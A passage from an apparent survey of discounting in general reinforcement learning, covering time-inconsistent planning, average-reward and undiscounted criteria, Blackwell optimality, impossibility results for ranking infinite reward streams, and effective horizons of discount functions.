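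This derivation justifies hyperbolic weights only at the start, not at every later age, because survival is evidence that the risk is low. By Bayes' rule, an agent that has survived for a time s lowers its mean estimate of the risk from κ to κ/(1 + κs). Its weight for a reward at a further delay t is then (1 + κs)/(1 + κ(s + t)). This is its original weight for the same date multiplied by 1 + κs, so the new column is a multiple of the old one, as the theorem requires. In the example with κ = 0.2, an agent that has survived 30 days values 110 dollars tomorrow at 106.9 dollars, so it still prefers them to 100 dollars today. An agent that plans over a mixture of possible risks would make this correction automatically.

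Fedus and colleagues also built a learning agent with approximately hyperbolic preferences. It learns separate values for many geometric discount factors and combines them. They found that learning over several horizons at once often improved Rainbow, a strong Atari-playing agent, whether or not the agent used hyperbolic weights.

Geometric discounting also becomes inconsistent over time if the factor changes with the agent's age. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (2023) studies agents that discount geometrically with a different factor at each step, so their objective keeps changing. In the delayed prize, an agent at step k prefers to wait one more step if its factor is above 1 − 1/(k+1)². With a constant factor of 0.9, it waits twice and takes 3/4 at step 3. If the factor rises with age as 1 − 1/(k+2)², it is always above the threshold, and the agent never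 takes the prize. A designer who gradually raises γ to make an agent more patient can therefore cause the same failure as a moving horizon.

### What small inconsistencies cost

The theorem's condition either holds or fails, and a computer that rounds its weights will never satisfy it exactly. Lattimore and Hutter therefore ask how much an agent loses if its columns are almost multiples of each other. Under the weights of column 1, the loss is the value of the best policy minus the value of what the agent actually does when it follows a new plan at every step.

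Let Δ(k, k+1) be the sum of the absolute differences between columns k and k+1 over all steps from k+1 onwards. Let t be the first step from which the remaining reward, weighted by column 1, is worth at most ε on average under any policy. Then

loss ≤ ε + Δ(1, 2) + Δ(2, 3) + … + Δ(t−1, t)

Small differences between neighbouring columns therefore cause only a small loss if their sum is also small. Multiplying a column by a constant does not affect the agent's choices, so one can scale the columns to match as closely as possible before applying the bound.

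The bound cannot be much tighter in general. Lattimore and Hutter construct an agent that, at each step, ignores the immediate reward and gives full weight to later ones, up to a last step. The agent moves along a path that it can leave at any point to collect a reward just below 1 at every step from then on. This reward is slightly higher the further along it leaves. The agent therefore always moves on, planning to leave at the next step, and ends up with nothing as measured by the weights of column 1. Its loss is close to the full sum of the differences.

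The most useful application is to truncated search. Suppose the true weights are consistent and have a finite sum, but the agent can search only N steps ahead and sets all later weights to zero. Its table is inconsistent because the search reaches one new step each time. Neighbouring columns differ only in the weight of that step, so the loss is at most the total weight of steps N+1 to 2N, which falls to zero as N grows.

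For geometric weights of 0.9ᵗ, which add up to 9, the bound is 2.04 for N = 10, 0.96 for N = 20 and 0.05 for N = 50. These figures are for the loss calculated with the first step's truncated weights. Using the full weights adds at most the total weight beyond step N, which is another 0.05 for N = 50. Replanning with a deep but limited search therefore does little harm if discounting makes the omitted steps unimportant.

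This guarantee disappears without discounting. For a moving horizon of h steps with equal weights, each new step has weight 1, so the bound adds up to h, which is the most the agent could lose anyway. A deeper search therefore brings no protection. In the delayed prize example, by contrast, an agent that discounts by 0.9 but looks only two steps ahead takes the prize at step 3, just as it would with an unlimited search. It compares taking the prize now with waiting one more step, which gives 0.5 against 0.6 at step 1, 0.667 against 0.675 at step 2, and 0.75 against 0.72 at step 3.

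### An agent that expects to change its mind

So far, the agent has assumed at every step that it will carry out its current plan. An agent that knows its later weights can predict that it won't. Lattimore and Hutter compare such an agent to a recovering alcoholic who pours the alcohol away in the morning, knowing that temptation will be stronger in the evening.

They model this as a game with one player for each time step. The player at step k chooses only that step's action and judges the whole outcome by column k. In their example, the agent can take a reward of 4 at step 1 and nothing afterwards, or accept a reward of 1 and choose again at step 2. At age 1, the weights for steps 1, 2 and 3 are 2, 1 and 2. At age 2, the weights for steps 2 and 3 are 3 and 1.

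| Rewards at steps 1, 2 and 3 | Value at age 1 | Value at age 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0 | 8 | – |
| 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

An agent that trusts its own plan passes up the reward of 4 to get the outcome worth 9. At step 2 its weights have changed, so it takes the reward of 3, which is worth only 5 by its original weights. An agent that foresees this takes the reward of 4 immediately, for a value of 8.

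The general form of this solution is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which here means a policy from which no single player can gain by deviating, at any history, as long as all the others keep to it. Lattimore and Hutter prove that at least one exists for every environment and every table of weights, provided that late rewards in the environment fade quickly enough when the weights have an infinite sum.

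Their proof starts by setting all rewards after some step n to zero. This makes the game finite, so they can solve it backwards from its last step. Each initial stretch of the game allows only finitely many policies, so as n grows, some of these solutions agree over longer and longer stretches. These converge to a policy for the infinite game, which is also an equilibrium because rewards far in the future count for so little. If the weights are consistent, all players want the same thing, and every equilibrium is as good as the agent's best plan.

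In the delayed prize with h = 2, foresight prevents endless waiting. If the next player is going to take the prize, the current player prefers to wait, because the prize will be larger and the next step still counts. If the next player is going to wait, the current player gets nothing by waiting, and so takes the prize. The players must therefore alternate, which leaves exactly two equilibria:

- Players at odd steps take the prize, so the agent receives 1/2 at step 1.
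- Players at even steps take the prize, so the agent receives 2/3 at step 2.

Both are stable, but they lead to different rewards. Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the player at step 1 should choose the better one by waiting, since it moves first. This works only if the player at step 2 draws the same conclusion and doesn't wait for step 3. The ambiguity grows with the horizon because, by the same reasoning, an agent that counts h steps has h equilibria, one for each step from 1 to h at which it could take the prize.

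An equilibrium policy may also differ from every policy that maximises a single weighted sum of rewards. To show this, Lattimore and Hutter add an opening step in which chance selects one of two branches. The first is the game in the table, where the agent takes the 4. In the second, the tempting reward of 3 is reduced to 1, so the later player does not take it and the agent can safely pass up the 4 to collect 1, 1 and 3. The change in this reward, which the agent collects in neither branch, leads it to choose 4, 0, 0 over 1, 1, 3 in the first branch and the reverse in the second. No fixed set of weights can produce both choices, because each sequence's rewards arrive at the same steps in both branches.

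Lattimore and Hutter consider the equilibrium policy arguably rational, but it requires the agent to know all its later weights in advance. They conclude that the lack of a unique solution is another reason to choose consistent weights. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* traces research on the game from Strotz through work in the 1960s and 1970s to two papers from 2021.

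### Experiments with a planning agent

Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, tested several discount functions on an implemented agent. They extended the browser platform from Aslanides's thesis so that its agents could use any discount function. They chose the informed agent, so that only the discounting could cause differences in behaviour, and used the tree search of Veness and colleagues for planning.

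At every step, the agent could either take a small reward of 4, which sent it back to the start, or work. If it worked for six steps in a row, it received nothing for the first five and 1,000 for the sixth. Over 200 steps, an agent that always worked collected 33,000, and one that always took the small reward collected 792.

For geometric and hyperbolic discounting, the agent searched 10 steps ahead with 10,000 sampled futures per decision. For power discounting, it searched 7 steps ahead with 100,000 samples and a lower exploration constant (0.001 instead of 0.01). A lower constant makes the search spend fewer samples on branches that look poor. Lamont and colleagues changed these settings because power weights shrink as the agent ages, and the exploration term would otherwise have outweighed the differences in value.

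At each step they also read the agent's current plan from its search tree. They counted an action as inconsistent if it differed from what the agent had planned, one step earlier, to do at that step.

| Discount function | Behaviour | Total reward | Inconsistent actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, γ from 0.1 to 0.4 | Always took the small reward | 792 | 0 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.5 | Switched erratically | not stated | 0 |
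| Geometric, γ from 0.6 to 1.0 | Always worked for the large reward | 33,000 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic, κ from 1.0 to 1.6 | Always worked for the large reward | 33,000 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic, κ = 1.8 | Always took the small reward, but planned to start working at the next step | 792 | 200 |
| Hyperbolic, κ from 2.0 to 3.0 | Always took the small reward | 792 | 0 |
| Power, β = 1.01 | Took the small reward at first, then worked for the large one | 15,412 | 0 |

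The hyperbolic rows follow the published abstract. The longer version of the paper reverses the two ranges of κ, but the abstract is more plausible because a higher κ means less patience.

At κ = 1.8 the agent procrastinated. At each of the 200 steps it planned to take the small reward once more and then work for six steps, so it never started working. For every other value of κ tested, its actions matched its plans, although hyperbolic weights are always inconsistent. This is compatible with the theorem, which guarantees a change of plan in some environment but not in every one.

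The agent with power discounting took only the small reward for about 100 steps. It then began to collect the large reward, returning to the small one for a few steps in between. These returns became shorter, and in the last part of the run it pursued only the large reward. Lamont and colleagues attribute this to an effective horizon that grows with the agent's age.

The discount weights alone do not explain when these changes occurred. At κ = 1.8, the first large reward is worth 1,000/10 = 100 if the agent works immediately. Taking the small reward first gives 4 + 1,000/11.8 = 88.7, so an exact planner would start working at once. Even at κ = 3, the large reward is worth 62.5, while six small rewards total only 24 before discounting. An exact planner searching 10 steps ahead would start to procrastinate only at a κ of about 8.

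The same applies to power discounting. With β = 1.01, the weight at step 6 is 0.16 times the weight at step 1, so the large reward is worth about 164 from the beginning. The 100 steps of apparent short-sightedness must come from the tree search or some detail of the program. Lamont and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on suitable search settings, and that other versions of the software may need different settings to reproduce the hyperbolic results.

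## Counting an infinite future without discounting

The agent with a moving horizon never took the delayed prize because each step brought a new, larger reward into the range it counted. If an agent counts the whole future from the start, no new rewards come into range later. It needs no lifetime m or look-ahead h, and it counts every reward in full, however late it arrives.

### The case for an infinite horizon

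A fixed lifetime, a moving horizon and a constant discount factor each require the designer to choose a number that the agent's beliefs do not determine. Hutter points out that a constant discount factor γ also sets a time scale, of 1/(1 − γ) steps. An infinite horizon would remove the need to choose such a number.

Any finite horizon is also too short for some task. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* gives the example of an effective horizon of 5 steps, which is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. A longer horizon has the same problem, because for every n there is an environment like the one in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, where a lasting reward begins only after n steps without any. By contrast, an agent with an endless future would find a trial of the untested arm worthwhile for any w above 0, because the number of remaining steps that justifies the trial,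 (1 − w)/w, is always finite.

Economists also make a moral argument against discounting. *Sustainable Growth and the Green Golden Rule* (1993) objects that any positive discount rate treats present and far-future generations unequally, so the late effects of climate change or nuclear waste hardly matter in project evaluations. If each year has 0.95 times the weight of the year before, a loss 200 years from now counts for about 1/28,500 of the same loss today. This argument only partly applies to a single agent, because its time steps are moments in one run. Discounting them is unfair only if the rewards measure what happens to different people.

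### Totals that cannot be compared

The simplest rule is to add up all rewards and choose the policy with the highest expected total. *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (2018) states the usual objection that the sum can diverge if positive rewards never stop. An agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step and one that receives it at every thousandth step both collect an infinite total, so the rule ranks them equally.

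According to *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the plain total may be useful in the restricted set of environments where the rewards on every infinite history have a finite sum. The delayed prize belongs to this set because the agent can take it only once. But maximising the total fails there too, because taking the prize one step later always gives more, so for every policy there is a better one.

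A designer could settle for a policy that comes within 0.01 of the upper bound of 1. The agent could then take the prize at step 99. But the designer has to choose the 0.01, which determines how long the agent may have to wait, much as m did.

### Average reward

Dividing by the number of steps keeps the result finite. The average reward of a policy is the limit of

(r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ) / m

as m goes to infinity. The agent that receives 1 at every step has an average of 1, and the agent that receives 1 at every thousandth step has an average of 0.001.

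Researchers in reinforcement learning still use this measure for tasks without a natural end. *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs* (2026) describes the basic algorithm, Schwartz's R-learning. R-learning keeps a running estimate ρ of the average reward the current policy earns, and evaluates actions by how far their rewards exceed ρ. It updates ρ only after actions that follow the policy, because exploratory actions would distort the estimate.

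The main fault of the average is that no finite stretch of behaviour affects it. An agent can pull a lever that gives no reward for a million steps, switch to one that gives 1 per step, and still reach an average of 1. Waiting another million steps wouldn't lower the average either, so the agent has no reason to switch at any particular step, although never switching gives it an average of 0. The average also cannot rank policies in the delayed prize example, where every policy has a value of 0 because a single reward adds nothing to an average over infinitely many steps.

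The limit may also fail to exist. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* gives a sequence of rewards in runs that double in length.

| Rewards in the run | Steps so far | Total so far | Average so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| one 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.000 |
| two 0s | 3 | 1 | 0.333 |
| four 1s | 7 | 5 | 0.714 |
| eight 0s | 15 | 5 | 0.333 |
| sixteen 1s | 31 | 21 | 0.677 |
| thirty-two 0s | 63 | 21 | 0.333 |
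| sixty-four 1s | 127 | 85 | 0.669 |

Each run is longer than all the earlier runs together, so it always pulls the average back. Over time, the average keeps swinging between 1/3 and 2/3 and never converges.

A designer could use the lower limit, here 1/3, or the upper limit, here 2/3, since both exist for every bounded sequence. An agent that uses the lower limit would choose a lever that always gives 0.5 over the doubling runs, while one that uses the upper limit would choose the doubling runs.

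An agent that plans over a mixture must also choose whether to take the lower limit of the average reward in each environment and then the expectation, or to take the expectation first. Suppose it gives probability 0.5 to the doubling runs and 0.5 to the same sequence with 0s and 1s exchanged. The average reward in each sequence has a lower limit of 1/3, so the expected lower limit is 1/3. But the expected reward at every step is 0.5, so the lower limit of the expected average is 0.5. If offered a constant reward of 0.4 instead, the agent would accept under the first calculation and refuse under the second.

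These complications disappear in environments where the average always exists. The average then equals the long-run discounted value, if that also exists and the weights never increase. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* notes that researchers usually apply the average to environments where the agent can recover from any mistake. This is a severe restriction for a general agent because some losses are irreversible, and *General Discounting versus Average Reward* gives the example of losing an arm.

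### The limit of actions

Hutter proposed a way to reach an infinite horizon without comparing infinite totals. The agent works out the best action for a finite lifetime m, and the designer lets m grow.

Let a(m) be the best action at the current step for an agent with lifetime m, with a fixed rule for breaking ties. For each m, collect the best actions for that lifetime and for all longer ones:

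A(m) = {a(m), a(m+1), a(m+2), …}

As m grows, this set can lose actions but never gain any, and it is never empty. If the agent has finitely many actions, the set must therefore stay the same from some m onwards. Hutter lets the agent take any action in this final set, each of which is optimal for arbitrarily large m.

The final set contains exactly one action if a(m) settles on one action as m grows, and several if it does not. Suppose the opening action decides whether the agent receives the doubling runs or a constant 0.5. Over the next 7 steps, the doubling runs give 5 and the constant gives 3.5. Over the next 15 steps, the doubling runs still give 5 but the constant gives 7.5. The option with the larger total keeps changing as the horizon grows, so the final set contains both openings and the agent may choose either.

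The construction has no parameters, and it gives an action even when the totals and averages have no limit. Hutter first published it in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, where he also showed that it can produce very bad behaviour.

### Waiting and working for ever

In the delayed prize, waiting is the best action at step k for every lifetime longer than k. The final set therefore contains only waiting at every step, and the agent never takes the prize. As m grows, the value of the best plan approaches 1, while the policy that the limit produces has a value of 0. Each of this policy's actions belongs to an excellent plan for some long lifetime, but every such plan eventually takes the prize and this policy does not.

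The work-and-holiday environment, in which s consecutive days of work earn s² days off, leads to the same result in a different way. For a lifetime of s + s² days, the best plan is to work for the first s days and take the rest off.

| Lifetime in days | Days of work | Days of holiday | Share of days with reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 10 | 100 | 0.909 |
| 10,100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.990 |
| 1,001,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.999 |

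The highest total reward for such a lifetime m is m + ½ − √(m + ¼), so the share of days with reward approaches 1 as m grows, but the first day off also comes later. On any given day, working is the best action for all sufficiently long lifetimes. In the limit, the agent works every day and never receives any reward, which is the worst possible outcome. Repeating two days of work and four days off forever would give it an average reward of 2/3 per day.

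Average reward handles this environment better than the limit of actions does. An agent can work 1 day and take 1 off, work 2 days and take 4 off, work 3 days and take 9 off, and so on. The share of days it works shrinks towards zero, so its average reward approaches 1, the highest average any policy can have.

The agent in this example fails even though it knows the rules. Hutter thinks AIXI would probably fail too. After some experimenting, simple programs that describe the rule would dominate its mixture, and it would then postpone its holiday as the informed agent does.

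### Hutter's conjecture

Hutter attributed the failure to long-term dependence, since a reward today may depend on work done arbitrarily long ago. He conjectured that the limit gives correct behaviour for AIXI in "weakly separable" environments, which place some loose restriction on how the past affects the future. In an earlier paper, *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, he wrote that even the naive limit might exist, which would mean that a(m) itself converges.

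The conjecture is hard to test because Hutter never defined weak separability exactly. He listed several properties of environments roughly in order of generality, called the more general ones weakly separable, and said that he used the term qualitatively. One of these properties is farsightedness, which means that a(m) settles on a single value as m grows. The work-and-holiday environment is farsighted because a(m) settles on working. Hutter acknowledged that the limit makes no sense in at least one farsighted environment. If farsightedness were enough for weak separability, the conjecture would fail for the informed agent, and probably for AIXI too, so the conjecture needs a narrower definition of weak separability.

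Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, wrote that one could let the horizon m go to infinity for special classes of environments, but that AIXI's mixture belongs to none of them. He expected AIXI to be essentially independent of its parameters, including the horizon, but noted that this still needed a proof. He ranked this problem last in importance among the paper's open problems. Nobody appears to have published a proof or refutation since.

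A small mixture illustrates the difficulty. One lever always pays 0.5. With probability 1/2, a second lever is dead and always pays 0. Otherwise it pays 0 until its n-th pull and 1 from then on, where the overall probability is 1/4 for n = 1, 1/8 for n = 2, 1/16 for n = 3, and so on.

If the first n − 1 pulls of the second lever have paid nothing, the next one pays with probability 1/(2ⁿ + 2). By the formula for the untested arm, the agent should make the n-th pull only if more than 2ⁿ + 1 steps remain. If the lever never pays, an agent with a lifetime of 1,000 steps gives up after 9 pulls and one with a lifetime of a million steps after 19, so both lose very little.

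In the limit of actions, the agent never gives up, because for every n some lifetimes are long enough to justify the next pull. If the lever is dead, the agent receives 0 instead of 0.5 at every step for ever, even though the real environment is then just two levers with constant payments. A better policy would try the second lever only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on until it pays. The agent would eventually discover any reward there, and the trials would not lower its long-run average reward.

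This example does not refute the conjecture, because AIXI's mixture also includes environments in which the first lever leads to a delayed reward, and nobody has worked out how these possibilities balance. But the example does suggest that restricting the true environment may not be enough, because the agent plans using the mixture.

### Overtaking, bias and Blackwell optimality

Economists and control theorists have tried to evaluate the future without discounting it, using criteria that, unlike the average reward, take account of gains and losses over a finite period. Their methods work best in finite Markov decision processes, which have finitely many states and actions.

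By the overtaking criterion, one policy is at least as good as another if its expected total is at least as high for every lifetime from some m onwards. An agent that wastes a million steps before it switches to the better lever stays a million behind the agent that switches immediately, so the criterion ranks it lower. The criterion can't rank some other pairs, such as the doubling runs and the constant 0.5, because they keep exchanging the lead. HET Website's *Intertemporal Social Welfare Functions* points out that, because of such gaps, an option may be unbeaten without being better than all the others. The delayed prize has no unbeaten policy, because taking the prize one step later is always better.

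An agent can first maximise average reward, and then choose the policy with the highest bias among those that attain the maximum. If a policy has an average reward of g, its bias is the limit, as m grows, of its expected total reward over m steps minus m · g. If this difference swings periodically, the bias is its long-run average. A policy that receives 1 on every step has a bias of 0, while one that receives 0 for the first million steps and 1 on every step after that has a bias of −1,000,000.

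Hutter considered bias under the name of differential gain. It is well defined in Markov decision processes with a single recurrent class, meaning one set of states that the process keeps returning to. Elsewhere he accepted infinite values, since they can still be ranked, but he objected that in general environments the limit may not exist. The doubling runs, for example, have no bias because they have no average.

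Infinite values also cause problems. In the work-and-holiday environment, any policy with an average of 1 has to keep working from time to time, so its bias is −∞. All these policies tie, although some are much better than others. After about 350,000 days, an agent whose working periods grow by one day each time has worked about 5,100 days, while one whose working periods double has worked only about 1,000.

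A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor γ between some threshold and 1. Suppose one action gives a reward of 0.6 immediately and nothing at the next two steps. Another gives nothing immediately and 0.4 at each of the next two steps. Afterwards both lead to the same future. The second action is better if 0.4γ + 0.4γ² is greater than 0.6, which holds for every γ above about 0.823. A Blackwell-optimal policy therefore takes the second action, and the designer does not have to specify γ.

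The statistician David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite Markov decision process has a policy that is optimal for all discount factors γ below 1 but sufficiently close to it. It is enough to consider policies whose action depends only on the current state, and a finite process has finitely many of these. From a given state, the value of each policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. Two such functions are either identical or cross only finitely often, so their order stays the same once γ is past the last crossing.

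Blackwell optimality also takes account of the average and the bias. As γ approaches 1, the discounted total of a policy (before division by the remaining weight) is close to g/(1 − γ) + b, where g is the average reward per step and b is the bias. Blackwell optimality therefore ranks policies first by average, then by bias if their averages are equal, and then by the smaller terms if their biases are equal too.

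The proof does not extend to agents whose state is the whole history. Such an agent has infinitely many states and policies, so there may be no last crossing. In the delayed prize, the best step for taking the prize is 3 for γ = 0.9, 31 for γ = 0.999 and 316 for γ = 0.99999. No policy is optimal for all γ close to 1, and the limit of the best actions is again to wait for ever. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* warns that policies obtained by letting γ go to 1 can perform very poorly, and mentions the smaller terms as a possible remedy. They don't help here, because every policy has an average reward of 0 and its bias is the prize it collects, which has no maximum.

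Learning creates this difficulty even if every candidate environment is a finite process, because the agent's beliefs become part of the state and can take infinitely many values. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* concludes that it is unclear whether any undiscounted measure can cover almost every environment of interest.

### Rankings that treat all times equally

Economists have also studied whether any rule at all can rank infinite futures fairly. They describe a future as a stream of utilities, one for each generation, and take each utility from a set Y of real numbers. For an agent, the utilities are its rewards. Two conditions express fairness and efficiency:

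- Anonymity: exchanging the utilities of any two generations makes a stream neither better nor worse.
- Pareto: a stream that is at least as high as another everywhere, and higher somewhere, is better.

Diamond (1965), in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, examined what conditions on preferences imply about impatience. He found that no complete and transitive ranking of streams with utilities between 0 and 1 satisfies anonymity, Pareto and continuity together. Continuity means that small changes to a stream don't make its ranking jump, where the size of a change is the largest difference it makes in any single period.

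In 2003, Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra dropped the continuity condition and proved that no function assigning a real number to every stream can satisfy both anonymity and Pareto. *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto* (2020) stresses that their result holds even when Y contains only two numbers.

The proof needs only streams of 0s and 1s. It starts by listing all rational numbers between 0 and 1 in some order, as q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on. For each real number α between 0 and 1, let x(α) be the stream that has a 1 at step n if qₙ is below α, and a 0 otherwise. Let y(α) be the same stream with its first 0 changed to a 1. By Pareto, y(α) must have a higher value than x(α), so the two values are the ends of an interval.

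For any β larger than α, the stream x(β) contains all the 1s of x(α) and infinitely many more, while y(α) contains only one more. If that extra 1 is at a step where x(β) has a 0, anonymity lets us swap it with a 0 in y(α) at a step where x(β) has a 1. In either case, Pareto then makes x(β) better than y(α). The intervals for different values of α therefore never overlap. Each interval contains a rational number, so there would have to be as many rational numbers as real numbers, which is impossible.

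The rules for undiscounted reward avoid this contradiction in different ways, as does discounting.

| Rule | Anonymity | Pareto | Ranks every pair | Gives each stream a number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum, all weights positive | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Lower limit of average reward | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Overtaking | yes | yes | no | no |

Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero (2007), in *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams*, proved that no real-valued function preserves the ordering given by the overtaking criterion. An agent can still compare two policies by their expected totals for each horizon m, but it cannot compute values backwards through an expectimax tree, because that requires a number at every branch.

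Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that a complete ranking can satisfy anonymity and Pareto if it need not be continuous or come from a function. Luc Lauwers later showed that any such ranking yields a kind of set that mathematicians can obtain only with some form of the axiom of choice, so nobody can write the ranking down as an explicit rule, and an agent could not use it.

Weak Pareto is a less demanding condition, which requires one stream to rank above another only if its reward is higher at every step. Basu and Mitra showed in 2007 that no function satisfies both weak Pareto and anonymity if Y contains all numbers from 0 to 1, but that such a function exists for some smaller sets. AIXI has finitely many possible rewards, so ranking streams by their lowest reward would satisfy both conditions. This would be a poor guide to action, because a stream with a single reward of 0 would rank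 no higher than a stream of only 0s.

Infinite Pareto ranks one stream above another if it is never lower and is higher at infinitely many steps. *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders* (2020) reports that no function satisfies both this condition and anonymity when Y has at least two elements. Researchers are still looking for workable conditions, for example in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (2026).

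An agent does not need to rank every possible stream if it can find a best policy in its own environment. In the delayed prize, however, no policy is best under any ranking that satisfies anonymity and Pareto. Anonymity implies that a reward of k/(k+1) is as good at step k+1 as at step k, and Pareto implies that the larger prize available at step k+1, (k+1)/(k+2), is better. Each later date is therefore preferred to the one before, regardless of how the ranking treats infinite sums.

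Ranking policies by average reward, which gives up the Pareto principle, makes them all tie, including the one that never takes the prize. Giving up anonymity instead allows later rewards to count for less. If the weights have a finite sum, the weighted prize shrinks towards zero as the agent waits, so there is a best step at which to take it.

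## Discount functions and how far ahead each makes the agent look

If the weights have a finite sum, every policy has a finite value, because the weighted rewards from step k onwards cannot add up to more than Γₖ, the total weight remaining. Which policy has the highest value depends on the weights. Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, compares a steady agent that earns 0.5 per step with a searching agent that earns 0.1 per step for 90 steps and 1 per step from then on. The steady agent leads by 50 to 19 after 100 steps but trails by 500 to 919 after 1,000. If s is the share of the total weight that lies after step 90, the searching agent's value is 0.1(1 − s) + s, which exceeds the steady agent's 0.5 when s is above 4/9. With geometric weights γᵏ, this requires a γ above about 0.991.

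### Why a best policy exists

Every policy can have a finite value without any policy being best, as the undiscounted delayed prize showed. Leike cites a theorem of Lattimore and Hutter that every environment has an optimal policy if the weights have a finite sum, the rewards are bounded, and the agent has finitely many actions and percepts.

To see why, take a sequence of policies whose values approach the upper limit. There are only finitely many ways to act at the first step, so infinitely many of these policies agree there. Among those, infinitely many also agree at the second step. Repeating this at every step gives a new policy that agrees with infinitely many members of the sequence up to any given step. Two policies that agree up to step n differ in value by at most Γₙ₊₁/Γ₁, which shrinks to zero as n grows, so the new policy attains the upper limit.

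In the delayed prize example, as n grows, the policies "take the prize at step n" approach the policy of never taking it, which is worth 0. With discounting, their values also approach 0, so the jump in value that occurs without discounting disappears.

The other conditions matter too. If the prize grew by 10 per cent per step without a ceiling and the agent had γ = 0.95, each step of waiting would multiply the weighted prize by 1.045, so there would be no best step at which to take it. An agent with infinitely many actions, the n-th of which gives a reward of n/(n+1), has no best action even if it acts for only one step.

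### The effective horizon

*General Discounting versus Average Reward* defines the effective horizon at step k as the smallest h for which

Γₖ₊ₕ ≤ ½ · Γₖ

At least half of the remaining weight then lies in the next h steps. Leike's definition replaces one half with any share ε, so Hₖ(ε) is the smallest h for which Γₖ₊ₕ/Γₖ ≤ ε.

For geometric weights, the ratio Γₖ₊ₕ/Γₖ is γʰ, whatever the agent's age. With γ = 0.95, the half-weight horizon is 14 steps, and after 90 steps less than 1 per cent of the weight is left. The common rule of thumb, 1/(1 − γ), gives 20 steps, which hold about 64 per cent of the weight. The expression equals Γₖ/γₖ, the number of steps the remaining weight would last if every step used as much as the current one.

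The effective horizon limits what an agent can lose by planning only up to some step m. Rewards after step m contribute at least 0 and at most Γₘ₊₁/Γₖ to the value of any policy. Write δ for this upper limit, V for the full value of a policy and Vᵐ for the part that comes from rewards up to step m. Let p be the policy with the highest V and q the policy with the highest Vᵐ. Then

V(p) ≤ Vᵐ(p) + δ ≤ Vᵐ(q) + δ ≤ V(q) + δ

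The outer inequalities hold because the later rewards add between 0 and δ = Γₘ₊₁/Γₖ, and the middle one holds because q is best up to step m. An agent that follows q therefore loses at most δ, even if it acts badly after step m. With γ = 0.95, an agent that plans 90 steps ahead loses less than 0.01 in value, where the value is at most 1.

No smaller bound would hold for every environment. Suppose one opening action never leads to any reward, and another leads to no reward up to step m and a reward of 1 at every later step. An agent that plans only to step m is indifferent between them, so it may choose the first and lose the full δ.

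The bound applies to a single plan that the agent carries out without revising it. An agent that replans to the same depth at every step may lose more, as the bound for changing plans showed.

### How fast the weights fall

The table compares the main discount functions in the literature. K(k) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the step number k.

| Discount | Weight of step k | Weight still to come | Half-weight horizon | Growth with age |
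|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, γ below 1 | γᵏ | γᵏ/(1 − γ) | ln 2 / ln(1/γ) | none |
| Quadratic | 1/(k(k+1)) | 1/k | k | in proportion to age |
| Power, β above 1 | k^−β | about k^(1−β)/(β − 1) | about (2^(1/(β−1)) − 1) · k | in proportion to age |
| Near-harmonic, from step 2 | 1/(k · ln²k) | about 1/ln k | about k² | with the square of age |
| Universal | 2^−K(k) | no formula | no formula | faster than any computable function |

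The quadratic weights 1/(k(k+1)) sum to 1/k from step k onward, because each weight equals 1/k − 1/(k+1) and all terms after the first 1/k cancel. An agent with these weights looks 10 steps ahead at step 10 and 1,000 steps ahead at step 1,000.

With power weights, the agent looks ahead by a multiple of its own age that depends on the exponent β. The multiple is 3 for β = 1.5, 1,023 for β = 1.1, and about 10³⁰ for β = 1.01, the value that Lamont and colleagues tested.

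The exponent must be above 1 because the harmonic weights 1/k have an infinite sum. Near-harmonic weights fall just fast enough to have a finite sum, and their half-weight horizon is about 90 steps at step 10 and about a million steps at step 1,000.

Leike also lists weights of e^(−√k)/√k, which fall faster than any power of k but more slowly than geometric weights. Their half-weight horizon grows with the square root of age and is about 139 steps at step 10,000. (Leike's formula gives about half that, apparently because it lacks a factor of 2.)

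### What falls within a growing horizon

*General Discounting versus Average Reward* uses simple reward sequences to show how the growth of the horizon affects value in the long run. In one, each run of identical rewards is one step longer than the last: one 1, two 0s, three 1s, four 0s, and so on. The average reward converges to 1/2.

With geometric discounting, the agent's value never converges to 1/2. If γ = 0.95, the value is above 0.99 at the start of the run of 99 ones, because that run fills nearly the whole horizon, and below 0.01 at the start of the next run, of 100 zeros. With quadratic discounting, the value does converge to 1/2. At the start of the run of 99 ones, the agent is at step 4,852 and looks another 4,852 steps ahead, which covers about 40 runs.

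If each run is twice as long as the one before, a horizon equal to the agent's age covers exactly one run. The value under quadratic discounting then keeps oscillating between 1/3 and 2/3, as the average reward does. Under near-harmonic discounting, the horizon covers more and more runs as the agent ages, so the value converges to 1/2 even though the average reward has no limit.

The paper formalises and proves these observations for weights that never increase. If the horizon grows at least in proportion to age, the discounted value converges whenever the average does, and the converse holds if the horizon grows at most in proportion to age. The exact conditions use Γₖ/γₖ in place of the effective horizon. Power weights meet both conditions, so under them one limit exists if and only if the other does.

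### When each agent takes the delayed prize

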